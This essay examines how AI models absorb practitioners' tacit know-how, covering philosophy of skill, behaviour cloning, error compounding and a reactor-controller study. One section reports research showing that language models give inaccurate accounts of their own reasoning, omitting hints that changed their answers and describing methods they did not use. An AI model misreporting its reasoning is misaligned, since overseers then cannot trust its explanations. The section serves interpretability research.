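# Practical know-how absorbed by AI models and lost to practitioners

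## What is practical know-how, and how does a model absorb it?

Practical know-how is the ability to do a task well in its real setting. Examples include keeping a distillation column steady, sensing that something is wrong with a document, and judging whether sea ice will bear a hunter's weight. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Practitioners, the people who do the work, have traditionally passed it on through apprenticeship and long practice side by side. Organisations can now also capture know-how, which means training an AI model on records of practitioners' work so that it can do some of that work. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which nobody can read like a manual. Factories, offices, farms and Indigenous communities all face the unresolved question of whether capture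 preserves know-how or leaves people without it. The answer affects whether anyone could later correct or rebuild a system that depends on that know-how.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacked the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing facts about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his arguments and the replies. Ryle argued that the view leads to a regress. If every intelligent act required first considering a proposition, then considering that proposition, which people also do well or badly, would require considering another, and nobody would ever begin. He also argued that a stupid player would not become clever just by being told a set of truths, whatever they were. He thought teachers could impart a truth in a moment but had to instil a procedure gradually.

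Philosophers who hold that know-how is knowledge of facts reply that people can consider a proposition automatically, as a driver does when braking at a red light, and that this stops the regress. They have more trouble with the case of an instructor who points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner, "you could swim like that". The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to swim. These philosophers usually reply that knowing how to swim requires grasping the fact in a distinctively practical way. Carlotta Pavese models this kind of grasp on a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already execute. Critics find the notion obscure, and some suspect that it presupposes the know-how it is meant to explain. On either view, the learner needs something that the instructor's sentence did not supply.

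The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people know things they cannot tell because, in a skilled act, they attend to the whole and merely rely on the parts. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. Polanyi cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables, but when asked, they named the wrong ones. Polanyi accepted that researchers can often identify the parts of a skill afterwards, for example by studying a worker's movements. But a pupil who has practised every part still has to find the knack of coordinating them, which no instruction can teach.

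In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James Scott (1998) used the Greek word metis for practical knowledge gained through long experience of one place or trade. He was interested in how closely this knowledge is tied to a place. For example, when a large ship nears a major port, the captain usually hands control to a local pilot. The captain has the more general skill of navigation, but the pilot knows the harbour's sandbars, unmarked reefs and currents, and how to bring a ship in at night. Much of the pilot's knowledge would be useless in another port.

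### What a record of work can hold

A model can learn only what its training records contain, directly or by implication. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: relational knowledge, which people could describe if someone made the effort; somatic knowledge, which lies in the body; and collective knowledge, which belongs to a society. This distinction helps to show what the training records are likely to contain.

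Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because somebody is keeping a secret, or because an expert does not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Records can hold a good deal of this knowledge even if nobody meant to record it. Suppose an operator always opens one valve slowly because it sticks, and has never mentioned it. The plant's log includes the slow openings, and a model trained on the log will probably open the valve slowly too. The log doesn't give the reason, so nobody learns from the model that a new valve would make the habit pointless. If the operator relies on a smell or a sound that no instrument measures, the log includes the action but not its cue. A model can then learn the habit only to the extent that some logged quantity varies with that smell or sound.

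Ordinary work records contain much less somatic knowledge. A surgeon's notes list the steps of an operation but not how hard the hand presses, though cameras and force sensors could capture some of this. Collins thinks people could in principle make this knowledge explicit. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) reports his view that the physics of cycling is fully explicable but riders can't calculate fast enough to use it. The paper disagrees, arguing that tacit knowledge is structurally impossible to write down, however good recording tools become. A model can be trained without settling this disagreement, because it needs measurements of skilled movement rather than a description. The disagreement matters when someone wants the model's skill explained in words.

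Collective knowledge is harder for a model to absorb. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine could do much of the baker's work, but the exception is judging how far a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that standard is social. A model can learn to match these judgements from a record of thousands of accepted and rejected loaves, but it will match the standard only until the standard changes.

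Standards and methods do change, often through the work itself. The economist Michael Piore, who watched factories install new equipment over several decades, writes in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate* that the workers who take over a machine come to understand it differently from the engineers who designed it, have great trouble saying how, and often alter the machine. He cites a Swedish ironworks, Horndal, where productivity rose by an average of two per cent a year over 15 years without new capital investment. Piore argues that tacit knowledge is closer to a language, which outgrows any grammar book through use, and that economists who treat it as a stock are wrong. A model's owners can retrain it on newer records, as long as people are still doing the work and leaving records of it.

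Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants that neural networks have brought startling improvements in handling language, and that they could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. But *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), which he wrote with Thorne, attributes the intelligence to the people whose writing the models learn from. One of its examples is "overshadowing", in which people have discussed a familiar puzzle so much that a model still gives the usual answer after a small change to the puzzle has made that answer nonsense. Newer models may well get any particular puzzle right, so the more durable part of the argument is that they depend on a community that keeps talking and judging.

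Most jobs combine all these kinds of know-how. Riding a bicycle through traffic takes balance, which is somatic, and a sense of what other road users will tolerate, which is collective. A record of the ride could capture much of one and almost none of the other.

### From records to weights

Training starts from examples that each pair a situation with what the practitioner did. For a distillation column, the situation might be a temperature reading and the action a change to the steam valve. A very small model might have a single weight, *w*, and predict the change to the valve by multiplying *w* by the number of degrees the column is too cold. In one record, the column was 2 degrees too cold and the operator opened the valve by 3 points. If *w* starts at 1, the model predicts 2 points, which is off by 1. A common measure of error is the square of this difference, which here is also 1.

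The next step is to ask which way to move the weight. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to *w*: 2 × (2 − 3) × 2 = −4. The slope is negative, so raising *w* reduces the error. The training program takes a small step in that direction, following the rule

new *w* = old *w* − step size × slope.

With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises from 1 to 1.2, the prediction becomes 2.4, and the squared error falls to 0.36. The program repeats this many times over thousands of records, and *w* settles near the value that makes the total error smallest, which would be about 1.5 if the other records resemble this one. Training a model to output the action an expert took is called behaviour cloning, and it is one of several ways of learning from records. Language models learn by much the same procedure, but they predict the next piece of text. An organisation usually takes an existing model and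 trains it further on its own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

Anyone could read the toy model's rule, which was to open the valve by a point and a half for each degree of cold. A working model has anything from thousands to many billions of weights, arranged in layers that each feed into the next. Each prediction draws on a great many weights, which also contribute to other predictions. No one enters a rule such as "open the sticking valve slowly". The training program only adjusts the weights to reduce error, and if slow opening reduces it, the habit ends up spread across weights that also affect other behavior. Because no one has to state the rules, training can also pick up cues that the practitioner never named. Interpretability research recovers some of what a model has learned by examining its internal workings, but the model contains no list of rules that someone could print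 out.

### What codification loses and leaves behind

The older way to record know-how is codification, or putting it into rules, manuals or procedures, and it loses a great deal. Scott quotes the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who called the rules of a craft "mere abridgements of the activity itself", meaning that a person can master all of them and still be unable to do the work. Scott's industrial example is the attempt to run machine tools from numerical programs, which left out the small adjustments that machinists made for temperature, material and wear. One operator said that all you could do automatically was "produce scrap". Capture is attractive because a model trained on the machinists' adjustments might have kept some of them.

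Codification, though, produces something people can read. Scott retells a story from medical training about a physician, around 1900, who was remarkably good at diagnosing early syphilis but could not say how. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for several weeks, and the three eventually realised that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eye. After that, any doctor could look for it. The story may have been embellished, but it illustrates the difference between codifying know-how and training a model on it. A model trained on images of the patients and the physician's diagnoses could perhaps have matched him without anyone finding out about the tremor.

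Readable rules have not always stayed with the people who supplied the knowledge. Frederick Taylor, the founder of scientific management, wanted managers to gather workmen's traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules and formulae, so that managers could do the planning. Scott regards this as a means of control as much as of efficiency. Still, a worker who knew the job could read a rule and say what was wrong with it.

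The contrast with capture has become less sharp. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes language models that learn from experts' decisions and then put the tacit knowledge behind them into words for novices. Capture would then be a step toward codification that doesn't depend on experts being able to explain what they know. The result is still text, so Oakeshott's objection applies to it too, and a novice has to learn when and how to use it.

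### The case against romanticising metis

How much harm the loss of local knowledge does depends on how good the knowledge was. The economist Paul Seabright, reviewing Scott's book in the London Review of Books, accused him of choosing stories in which book learning fails. Seabright's counterexample is a vineyard in the Languedoc that a wealthy couple, Aimé and Véronique Guibert, bought in the early 1970s with no experience of making wine. They consulted two leading professors, one of oenology and one of wine geology, who told them that the site had a theoretically ideal microclimate and that great wine did not depend on a tradition that couldn't be passed on to outsiders. The Guiberts followed the science with extreme care. A French guide compared their first declared vintage, the 1978, to Château Lafite.

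One vineyard does not prove much, and the professors surely used judgement that was in no textbook. Seabright's stronger example is infant mortality, which fell dramatically as modern hygiene and public health replaced folk practices such as cutting umbilical cords with dirty, rusting sickles. He does not deny that metis is valuable, but he objects that Scott carefully acknowledges the benefits of systematic knowledge and then goes back to lamenting it.

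Scott qualifies his argument substantially, though, saying that he is not making a case against scientific knowledge as such and that people could welcome the loss of many practical skills, such as washing clothes on a washboard. He describes a Malaysian neighbour, Mat Isa, who saved a mango tree from red ants by luring black ants to nest in rolled palm fronds and setting them on the invaders. Scott has no doubt that Mat Isa would have used a cheap pesticide if the local shop had sold one.

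Seabright is right that the disappearance of a skill is not harmful in itself, and that each lost skill has to be compared with what replaced it. But his best example is of knowledge that people can learn. A midwife can find out why a clean blade matters, teach it to others and notice when a colleague gets it wrong. The example supports education and systematic knowledge that people can study, but it does not automatically apply to a model that gives good answers for reasons nobody can inspect.

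### From the filing cabinet to the classifier

Scott's main target was the state bureaucracy, which made society "legible" by sorting people and land into a few crude categories. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) see machine learning as continuing that project, because it too sorts people and things so that an organisation can act on them. But it discards far less information. In their example, Netflix places its viewers in more than two thousand "microcommunities". Such categories can shift as behaviour changes, and they can capture tacit information that a form with boxes would have lost. Machine learning is therefore an improvement with respect to Scott's complaint that official knowledge is too thin.

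A model is harder to contest than a written procedure. Farrell and Fourcade trace this problem through American lending. Redlining, the refusal of credit to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, was visible to anyone who looked at a map, and people could organise against it. Individual credit scores were harder to contest. Models that use signals as faint as a phone's average battery level are harder still, and even the specialists who build them often cannot explain what they do. Farrell and Fourcade are writing about people whom a system classifies, but practitioners whose work trained a model face a similar difficulty. An operator who thinks a written procedure is wrong can point to the line, whereas an operator who doubts a model has to show from its results that something is off, then persuade whoever controls the training to change it.

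People who argue about capture tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether the knowledge survives, which depends on whether the model can still hold the column steady after the operators have retired, including on days unlike any in the log. The second is who can reach the knowledge, use it, teach it and change it. A plant can do well on either question and badly on the other. It might have a model that runs the column as well as its best operator ever did, but the staff have no way to learn from it and only the vendor can alter it. Another plant might have only a manual that leaves out half of what the operators knew, though any of them can open it, teach from it and correct it.

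## Does imitating an expert preserve the expert's knowledge?

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of capture. A good clone does what the expert did in situations like the recorded ones, but this can fall well short of what the expert knew. The clone's own actions may lead it into situations the expert never got into, and the records show what the expert did but not why.

### What a clone learns to minimise

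The training data are *n* pairs, (*s*₁, *a*₁) to (*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ), where each *s* is a situation and each *a* is the action the expert took in it. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The training program searches for the policy with the smallest average loss,

(1/*n*) × [ℓ(π(*s*₁), *a*₁) + … + ℓ(π(*s*ₙ), *a*ₙ)],

where ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. For a valve setting, ℓ could be the squared difference. For a choice between separate actions, the most basic version, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write out formally, counts 1 for every mismatch and 0 for every match.

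The formula does not include whether the distillation column stayed steady. If the operator had a bad habit, a clone without it scores worse. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) say in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that people are often confused about this, and that designers generally do not intend an imitator to outperform its expert. The usual purpose is to have the expert's policy available when the expert is not or, if the expert is a slow computer program, to get similar answers faster.

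### Why small errors grow

Suppose a clone chooses a different action from the operator in only 1 per cent of the situations in the log. The operator's own actions produced those situations. Once the clone controls the column, a wrong move may leave it colder than the operator would ever have let it get, and the log has few examples of what to do there. That makes another mistake more likely, which would take the column further from anything in the log. This is distribution shift, where a model encounters situations unlike those in its training records, and in this case the model's own actions cause it.

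Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a worst-case bound on the extra mistakes made by a model that imitates an expert. Let ε be the model's error rate in the expert's situations and *T* the number of actions in the task. The chance of making at least one mistake is at most ε*T*. In the worst case every action after the first mistake is also wrong, which adds up to *T* more mistakes, so the expected number of extra mistakes is at most ε*T*². A controller that acts every 15 minutes acts 96 times a day. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 96², or about 92, so it doesn't rule out that a model that was right 99 per cent of the time on the expert's log would get nearly all of a day's actions wrong.

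The figure of 92 is an upper bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction, so one slip makes every later prediction wrong until a second slip happens to cancel it. With the same numbers, their formula for that case gives about 27 mistakes. A process that tends to stabilize by itself may produce far fewer.

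Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers train a first model on the expert's records, let it run, note the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each. They add the answers to the original records, train a new model on the whole set, and repeat. After several rounds, the data include badly disturbed columns that the expert would never have produced, and how the expert would correct them.

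The ceiling then becomes roughly *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add to the day's total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right quickly, *u* is small. When *u* is 1, the ceiling for the 96-action day is 0.01 × 96, or about one mistake. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole day whatever anybody does next, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. Also, ε now measures errors in the situations that the model's own actions lead to, which may be harder to learn than the expert's tidy ones.

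DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions after the model exists. A company that records an operator's work in the last months before retirement may have a good log but no expert available to answer those questions.

Foster and colleagues later showed that learning from records alone need not lead to quadratic growth. Their result uses a logarithmic loss, which penalises the model heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and a single policy covers every time step, growth is at most linear in *T*. The analysis requires a model that can match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is realistic for choosing between three buttons but not for setting a valve's position.

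Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for continuous actions such as valve positions, an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system is stable and recovers from disturbances by itself. The proof covers smooth, deterministic policies however they learn from expert records, including through offline reinforcement learning, which works out from the records which actions lead to good results. More complicated policies can avoid this problem, for example by committing to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that, in theory, merely acting on slightly old information reduces the compounding of errors as much as committing to several actions does.

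Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works well when the expert's records are spread widely enough over the possible situations. So a superb operator whose column rarely strays may leave a worse training set than a clumsier one who constantly has to recover.

### Cues that never reached the log

Experts also act on things that aren't recorded, such as the sound of a pump or a colleague's remark at shift change. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of an airline whose pricing staff know about seasonal patterns and outside events that are missing from the dataset. A model trained on that dataset cannot imitate the staff exactly. Its best output, by the usual squared-error measure, is the average of what they would have done given everything recorded so far.

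A model that imitates an expert can learn an average of the expert's actions that is a poor substitute for them. Suppose a pump rattles one day in five, and the operator cuts the flow by 10 points when it rattles and otherwise leaves it alone. If the instruments read the same every day, a model trained to imitate the operator by minimising squared error will cut the flow by 2 points every day, which the operator never did.

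Earlier entries in the log can help. If the operator cut the flow at eight o'clock, a model that sees that entry can treat the rest of the day as a rattling day. But when the model runs the plant alone, no operator makes that cut, so the model loses the clue. Earlier entries can also mislead. In the airline example, prices also moved with operating costs that the staff did not know about when they set their margins, so a naive clone would treat chance movements as part of the staff's skill. Shao and colleagues reduce this error by using entries old enough that the same chance disturbance no longer affects both the entry and the current price.

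### Mistaking an effect for a cause

More information can even make a clone worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images of both the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recorded driving, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. This is useless on the road, because the light stays off until the model brakes. A second model, trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, relies on the road and drives well. The first model's error is called causal confusion, which means relying on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of on what prompted it.

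The researchers tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the model's inputs. In the game Pong, models with this extra input played worse, even though they more accurately predicted expert moves that had been held out of training. The paper also reproduces earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which a model with access to the car's recent path predicted held-out records better than a model without it. However, it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Models are normally checked on held-out records, and in these cases that test favoured the model that performed worse.

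Researchers have since found fixes for particular cases, but Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They leave a robot's main model unchanged and train a small add-on to correct it, using data from the moments when a human operator takes over. If the add-on receives the main model's proposed action, its easiest solution is to cancel that action and relearn the whole task from a handful of examples. They fixed this by withholding the proposed action from the add-on. With two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at inserting a connector into a socket rose from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent. Like DAgger, the method needs an operator who can see when the connector is about to miss.

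### The Bridgewater experiment

Compounding is less of a concern when the task is to judge documents, since a wrong label on one document doesn't affect the next. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in June 2026, reports an experiment by the hedge fund Bridgewater on six such tasks. Three are to judge whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going, and whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. The fourth is to decide whether a research document contains fresh analysis or only recurring boilerplate, and to find the last page of any analysis. The last two are to find where the boilerplate begins in a document and in an email. Bridgewater's investors found these tasks trivial but got stuck when they tried to explain how they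 decided.

Accuracy in the experiment meant agreement with those investors. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged only about 50 per cent when the prompt just stated the task. The experts then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some tasks. For news articles, they asked for three labels instead of yes or no, so that a model could mark a small company's stock market debut as relevant but uninteresting. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it further. The best frontier model scored 78.2 per cent, just below the 80 per cent the investors expected of a system they could trust. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies that model as GPT 5.5.

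The team next fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, a model with openly available weights. The team had bought its first training labels from vendors whose staff were not experts, and many of the labels were wrong. To save the expert investors' time, the team trained a model on the vendors' labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the investors only the documents where the model's answer differed from the label. If a model can't reproduce a label it was trained on, the case is probably hard or the label is wrong. This method would miss mistakes that the vendors made so consistently that the model learned them.

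The model was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for a correct answer, so this was not plain behaviour cloning, but the labels still determined which answers counted as correct. Qwen started at 44.8 per cent, rose to 73.5 per cent with a standard training recipe, and reached 84.7 per cent after the team refined the recipe. By the team's count, the final model made about 30 per cent fewer mistakes than the best frontier model, at roughly a fourteenth of the cost per task.

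What the investors managed to write down raised performance from 50 per cent to the mid-70s, a gain of about 25 points. Labelling raised it to 84.7 per cent, a further gain of about 10 points, or 6.5 measured from the best frontier model. Much of the know-how that the investors struggled to articulate was therefore relational knowledge, in Collins's sense. The smaller part, which they could only show by labelling, took the system past 80 per cent. Thinking Machines presents this as evidence that the most important judgements are often the hardest to put into words, but the results seem to support a more modest claim.

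This split is rough because the comparison mixes scores from different models. The 50 per cent and mid-70s figures are averages over several models, 78.2 per cent is the best single model's score, and 84.7 per cent is the score of a different model that started lower. Qwen may also have learned from the labels some of what the other models got from the written instructions. A clean comparison would score one model with the bare prompt, with the experts' prompt and after fine-tuning. Both companies also stood to gain from the result. Thinking Machines provides the training service that the team used, and Bridgewater says in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, its own edition of the post, that it is building an "artificial investor".

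The team also argued that newer models were hardly improving at such tasks, since GPT 5.4 cost 43 per cent more than GPT 5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. Much stronger models have come out since, and neither company appears to have published a rerun with them. Written instructions may now work better than they did in June. Guo and colleagues got GPT-6 Astra to 99.6 per cent on a set of simulated robot tasks through prompting alone, though moving objects in a simulator is very different from matching an investor's taste in news.

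### A reactor controller that copies well and still breaks limits

Accuracy on single documents was the right measure for Bridgewater's investors, who cared about each document separately, but accuracy on single decisions can be the wrong measure for a controller. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (October 2026), Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis cloned a controller for a nuclear reactor that has to raise and lower its output with the demand for electricity. The expert was a computer program that uses the equations of the reactor core to plan the next half hour. The whole study took place in a simulator. The clone had to decide when to add boron to the cooling water and when to dilute it, while keeping the balance of power between the upper and lower halves of the core within 5 percentage points of a target.

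The training set had about 80,000 examples from 260 simulated runs of 48 hours, and the researchers used DAgger to add 100 more runs. They tested four versions of the clone on 1,000 new runs each. Working alone, the clones broke the safety limit in 2 to 8 per cent of runs. The version that matched the expert's actions most closely, with an average gap of 0.68 per cent, broke the limit in 4.7 per cent of runs. Another version had a slightly larger gap, 0.78 per cent, but broke the limit in 2.2 per cent. In one failure, rising demand suddenly began to fall about 15 hours into the run, and the clone let the balance drift too far.

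Most of the violations were small, but the test runs came from the same random generator as the training runs, so a real plant with ageing equipment could be harder. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, reached a related conclusion about robots by mathematical analysis. The low-level controller that carries out a clone's commands can amplify or damp the clone's errors, so the set-up with the lowest prediction error is not always the least likely to fail.

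The reactor clones worked much better when the expert program used their output as a first guess, then checked and improved it. With this arrangement, three of the four versions stayed within the limit in every run, and the fourth did so in 99.6 per cent of runs. The program also needed about 15 per cent less computing time than without the clone. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists other protections, including extra safety margins and projection, which replaces a forbidden action with a nearby permitted one. These protections all require someone to have written down the limits in a form that a program can check.

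### Polanyi's revenge

The reactor researchers had a good reason to train a model on knowledge that already existed as equations, because the clone runs faster. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks that people in AI often do the same without a good reason. In "Polanyi's Revenge", a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM, he accepts that learning from examples was the right approach for tasks such as recognising faces, where nobody can state what they know, but he objects to using it where people have explicit knowledge and are willing to share it. He had heard of companies that turned their standard operating procedures into data so that a model could learn the procedures from it. He compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told the procedures and insists on picking them up by watching.

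Kambhampati believes that such systems are harder to explain and to contest because they share little with the people around them except raw data. He mentions a commercially approved melanoma detector that was easily misled by surgical ink next to harmless moles. This resembles the brake light error. Any dermatologist could have said that the ink was irrelevant, but there is no way to tell that to a system that learns only from images.

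He expects the reply that human brains are also neural networks and eventually learned to share explicit knowledge, so artificial ones may too. In 2021 he thought they were far from doing so. Language models have since come much closer because they accept written advice, such as the Bridgewater prompts. That experiment still supports his main recommendation, because the advice produced the larger gain. It also supports the part he concedes, because the labels added something that the advice had not.

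### Is matching behaviour enough?

People usually judge whether somebody has a skill by their performance. The physician who recognised early syphilis without being able to say how certainly had the skill, and it would be odd to demand more of a model. Some philosophers find the comparison natural. Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, regards recent progress in AI as strong support for Polanyi's account of knowing, and argues that neural networks are a good model of how a body acquires habits. Driverless cars now carry passengers, and nobody had to write the whole skill down first. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said computers could never drive cars because nobody could set out the necessary skills as explicit instructions. Lowney still distinguishes living systems from mechanical ones.

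The brake-light model is the obvious counterexample. It matched a good driver almost perfectly in the records, yet nobody would say it knew when to brake. But its behaviour was also wrong as soon as it was on the road, so much of the disagreement is about how wide a range of situations the test should cover. It would be unfair to test a model on more than the expert could handle, since Scott's harbour pilot would be lost in another port. A fair test would cover the unusual days the pilot could have handled, including kinds that never occurred while records were being kept. Clones do have some of this range. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that they can handle unseen situations that share a structure with the recorded ones, and sometimes far larger problems than a slow expert program could manage.

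A good pilot also knows when not to bring the ship in. A clone's policy gives an action for every situation, familiar or not, and the basic loss rewards stopping to ask only if the records include moments when the expert did so. In the reactor study, the expert program checked every plan against the safety limit before acting. The clones learned the resulting actions but did not learn to check, and the researchers restored safety by putting the original program in charge again. Engineers can often add a safeguard like this, but the system then depends on knowledge that the clone did not absorb.

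Practitioners also improve their work, as the ironworkers at Horndal did for 15 years. Cloning cannot reproduce that improvement, because a model minimizes its loss by doing exactly what the expert did, so the practice stays as it was when the records ended. Inverse reinforcement learning comes closer by inferring the expert's goal from the records and then training a system to pursue it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that the resulting system can equal or surpass the expert, even in changed conditions. Some plant controllers trained towards explicit goals already outperform their operators. But many goals can fit the same records. An operator who always runs a column a little below its limit may be saving energy, protecting an old pump or following the instructions of a supervisor who left years ago, and someone who knows the plant has to identify the reason.

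## Is know-how in model weights harder to reach than know-how in a person's head?

Whether know-how is harder to reach in model weights than in a person's head depends on what someone wants to do with it: get an explanation of it, test it, inspect it, copy it, teach it or correct it. A colleague can ask an operator why the column always runs a little below its limit, which seems to make the operator's know-how easier to reach. But the operator's answer may be wrong, and nobody can read a brain directly either.

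### Asking for an explanation

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their own judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

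The paper also describes an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Within 45 seconds, the person typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning. Maier had shown some people a useless hint beforehand, and all of them said it had helped and the real one had not.

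Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their own behaviour using a general theory about what causes what. Their explanation is right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and otherwise tends to be wrong. An operator who reacts to a faint change in the sound of a pump might therefore sincerely credit the temperature gauge. However, Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and their participants were mostly students and shoppers, not experienced practitioners explaining their trade. Critics also disputed the statistics in some of the experiments. Ericsson and Simon (1984), quoted in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, defended verbal reports as "a rich source of data".

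Experts also leave a lot out when they describe their work. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) warn in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that surgical training depends on experts' descriptions, although experts in many fields omit critical information about their judgements and decisions. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and compared what they said with a full list of steps. On average, the experts left out 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time. These percentages are rough because the study had only three experts and the list included only five decisions. Structured interviews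 raised the share of all steps that the experts described from 44 per cent without prompting to 66 per cent.

A learner who watches an operation also sees the actions that the surgeon forgot to mention, and a surgeon who can't describe a grip can still notice that the learner's grip is wrong and correct it. Decisions are harder to learn by watching, because the learner may see no sign of an option that the surgeon considered and rejected.

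A model that only outputs valve positions cannot explain them. A language model can, but its explanations may be no better than those of the people who chose the stockings. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

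In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are old, and newer ones may mention such hints more often.

Know-how is somewhat easier to reach in a person's head than in model weights. An interviewer can draw out some of what an expert omits, and the expert can demonstrate the rest. A language model's account may describe how people usually do the task rather than how the model does it.

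### Testing with invented cases

The hint experiments were possible because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the hint, and the model keeps no memory of the first attempt, whereas an operator would remember it. Models also don't tire, so the researchers who cloned the reactor controller could put each version through 1,000 simulated runs, which would take a human operator years of shifts.

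People are also poor at predicting what they would do. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to new participants, all of them predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. A training simulator avoids this problem by recording what people actually do, but it takes a lot of their time.

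Testing with invented cases depends on somebody thinking of the right ones. The melanoma detector that surgical ink misled had won commercial approval. An operator may also object that an invented case could never happen on this column, which is useful to know, whereas a clone only outputs a valve position. Even so, a model is clearly easier to test than a person.

### Inspecting the inside

A model consists largely of small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for each input. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation and change any of them, which no scanner can do for a human brain. The hard part is working out what the activations mean.

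One way to look for knowledge inside a model is probing. Researchers collect inputs with and without some concept, record the model's activations, and fit a simple formula that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present. If the formula also works on new inputs, the activations contain that information. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) used probing to find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game.

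A concept can be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. Researchers test whether it affects the output by changing those activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, strengthened the activation pattern for a known chess concept and found that AlphaZero's moves then fitted the concept better.

Researchers also disagree about which units to study. Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons were a poor choice because many respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually address this by training a second model, a sparse autoencoder, that re-expresses the activations as a larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is supposed to represent one recognisable thing.

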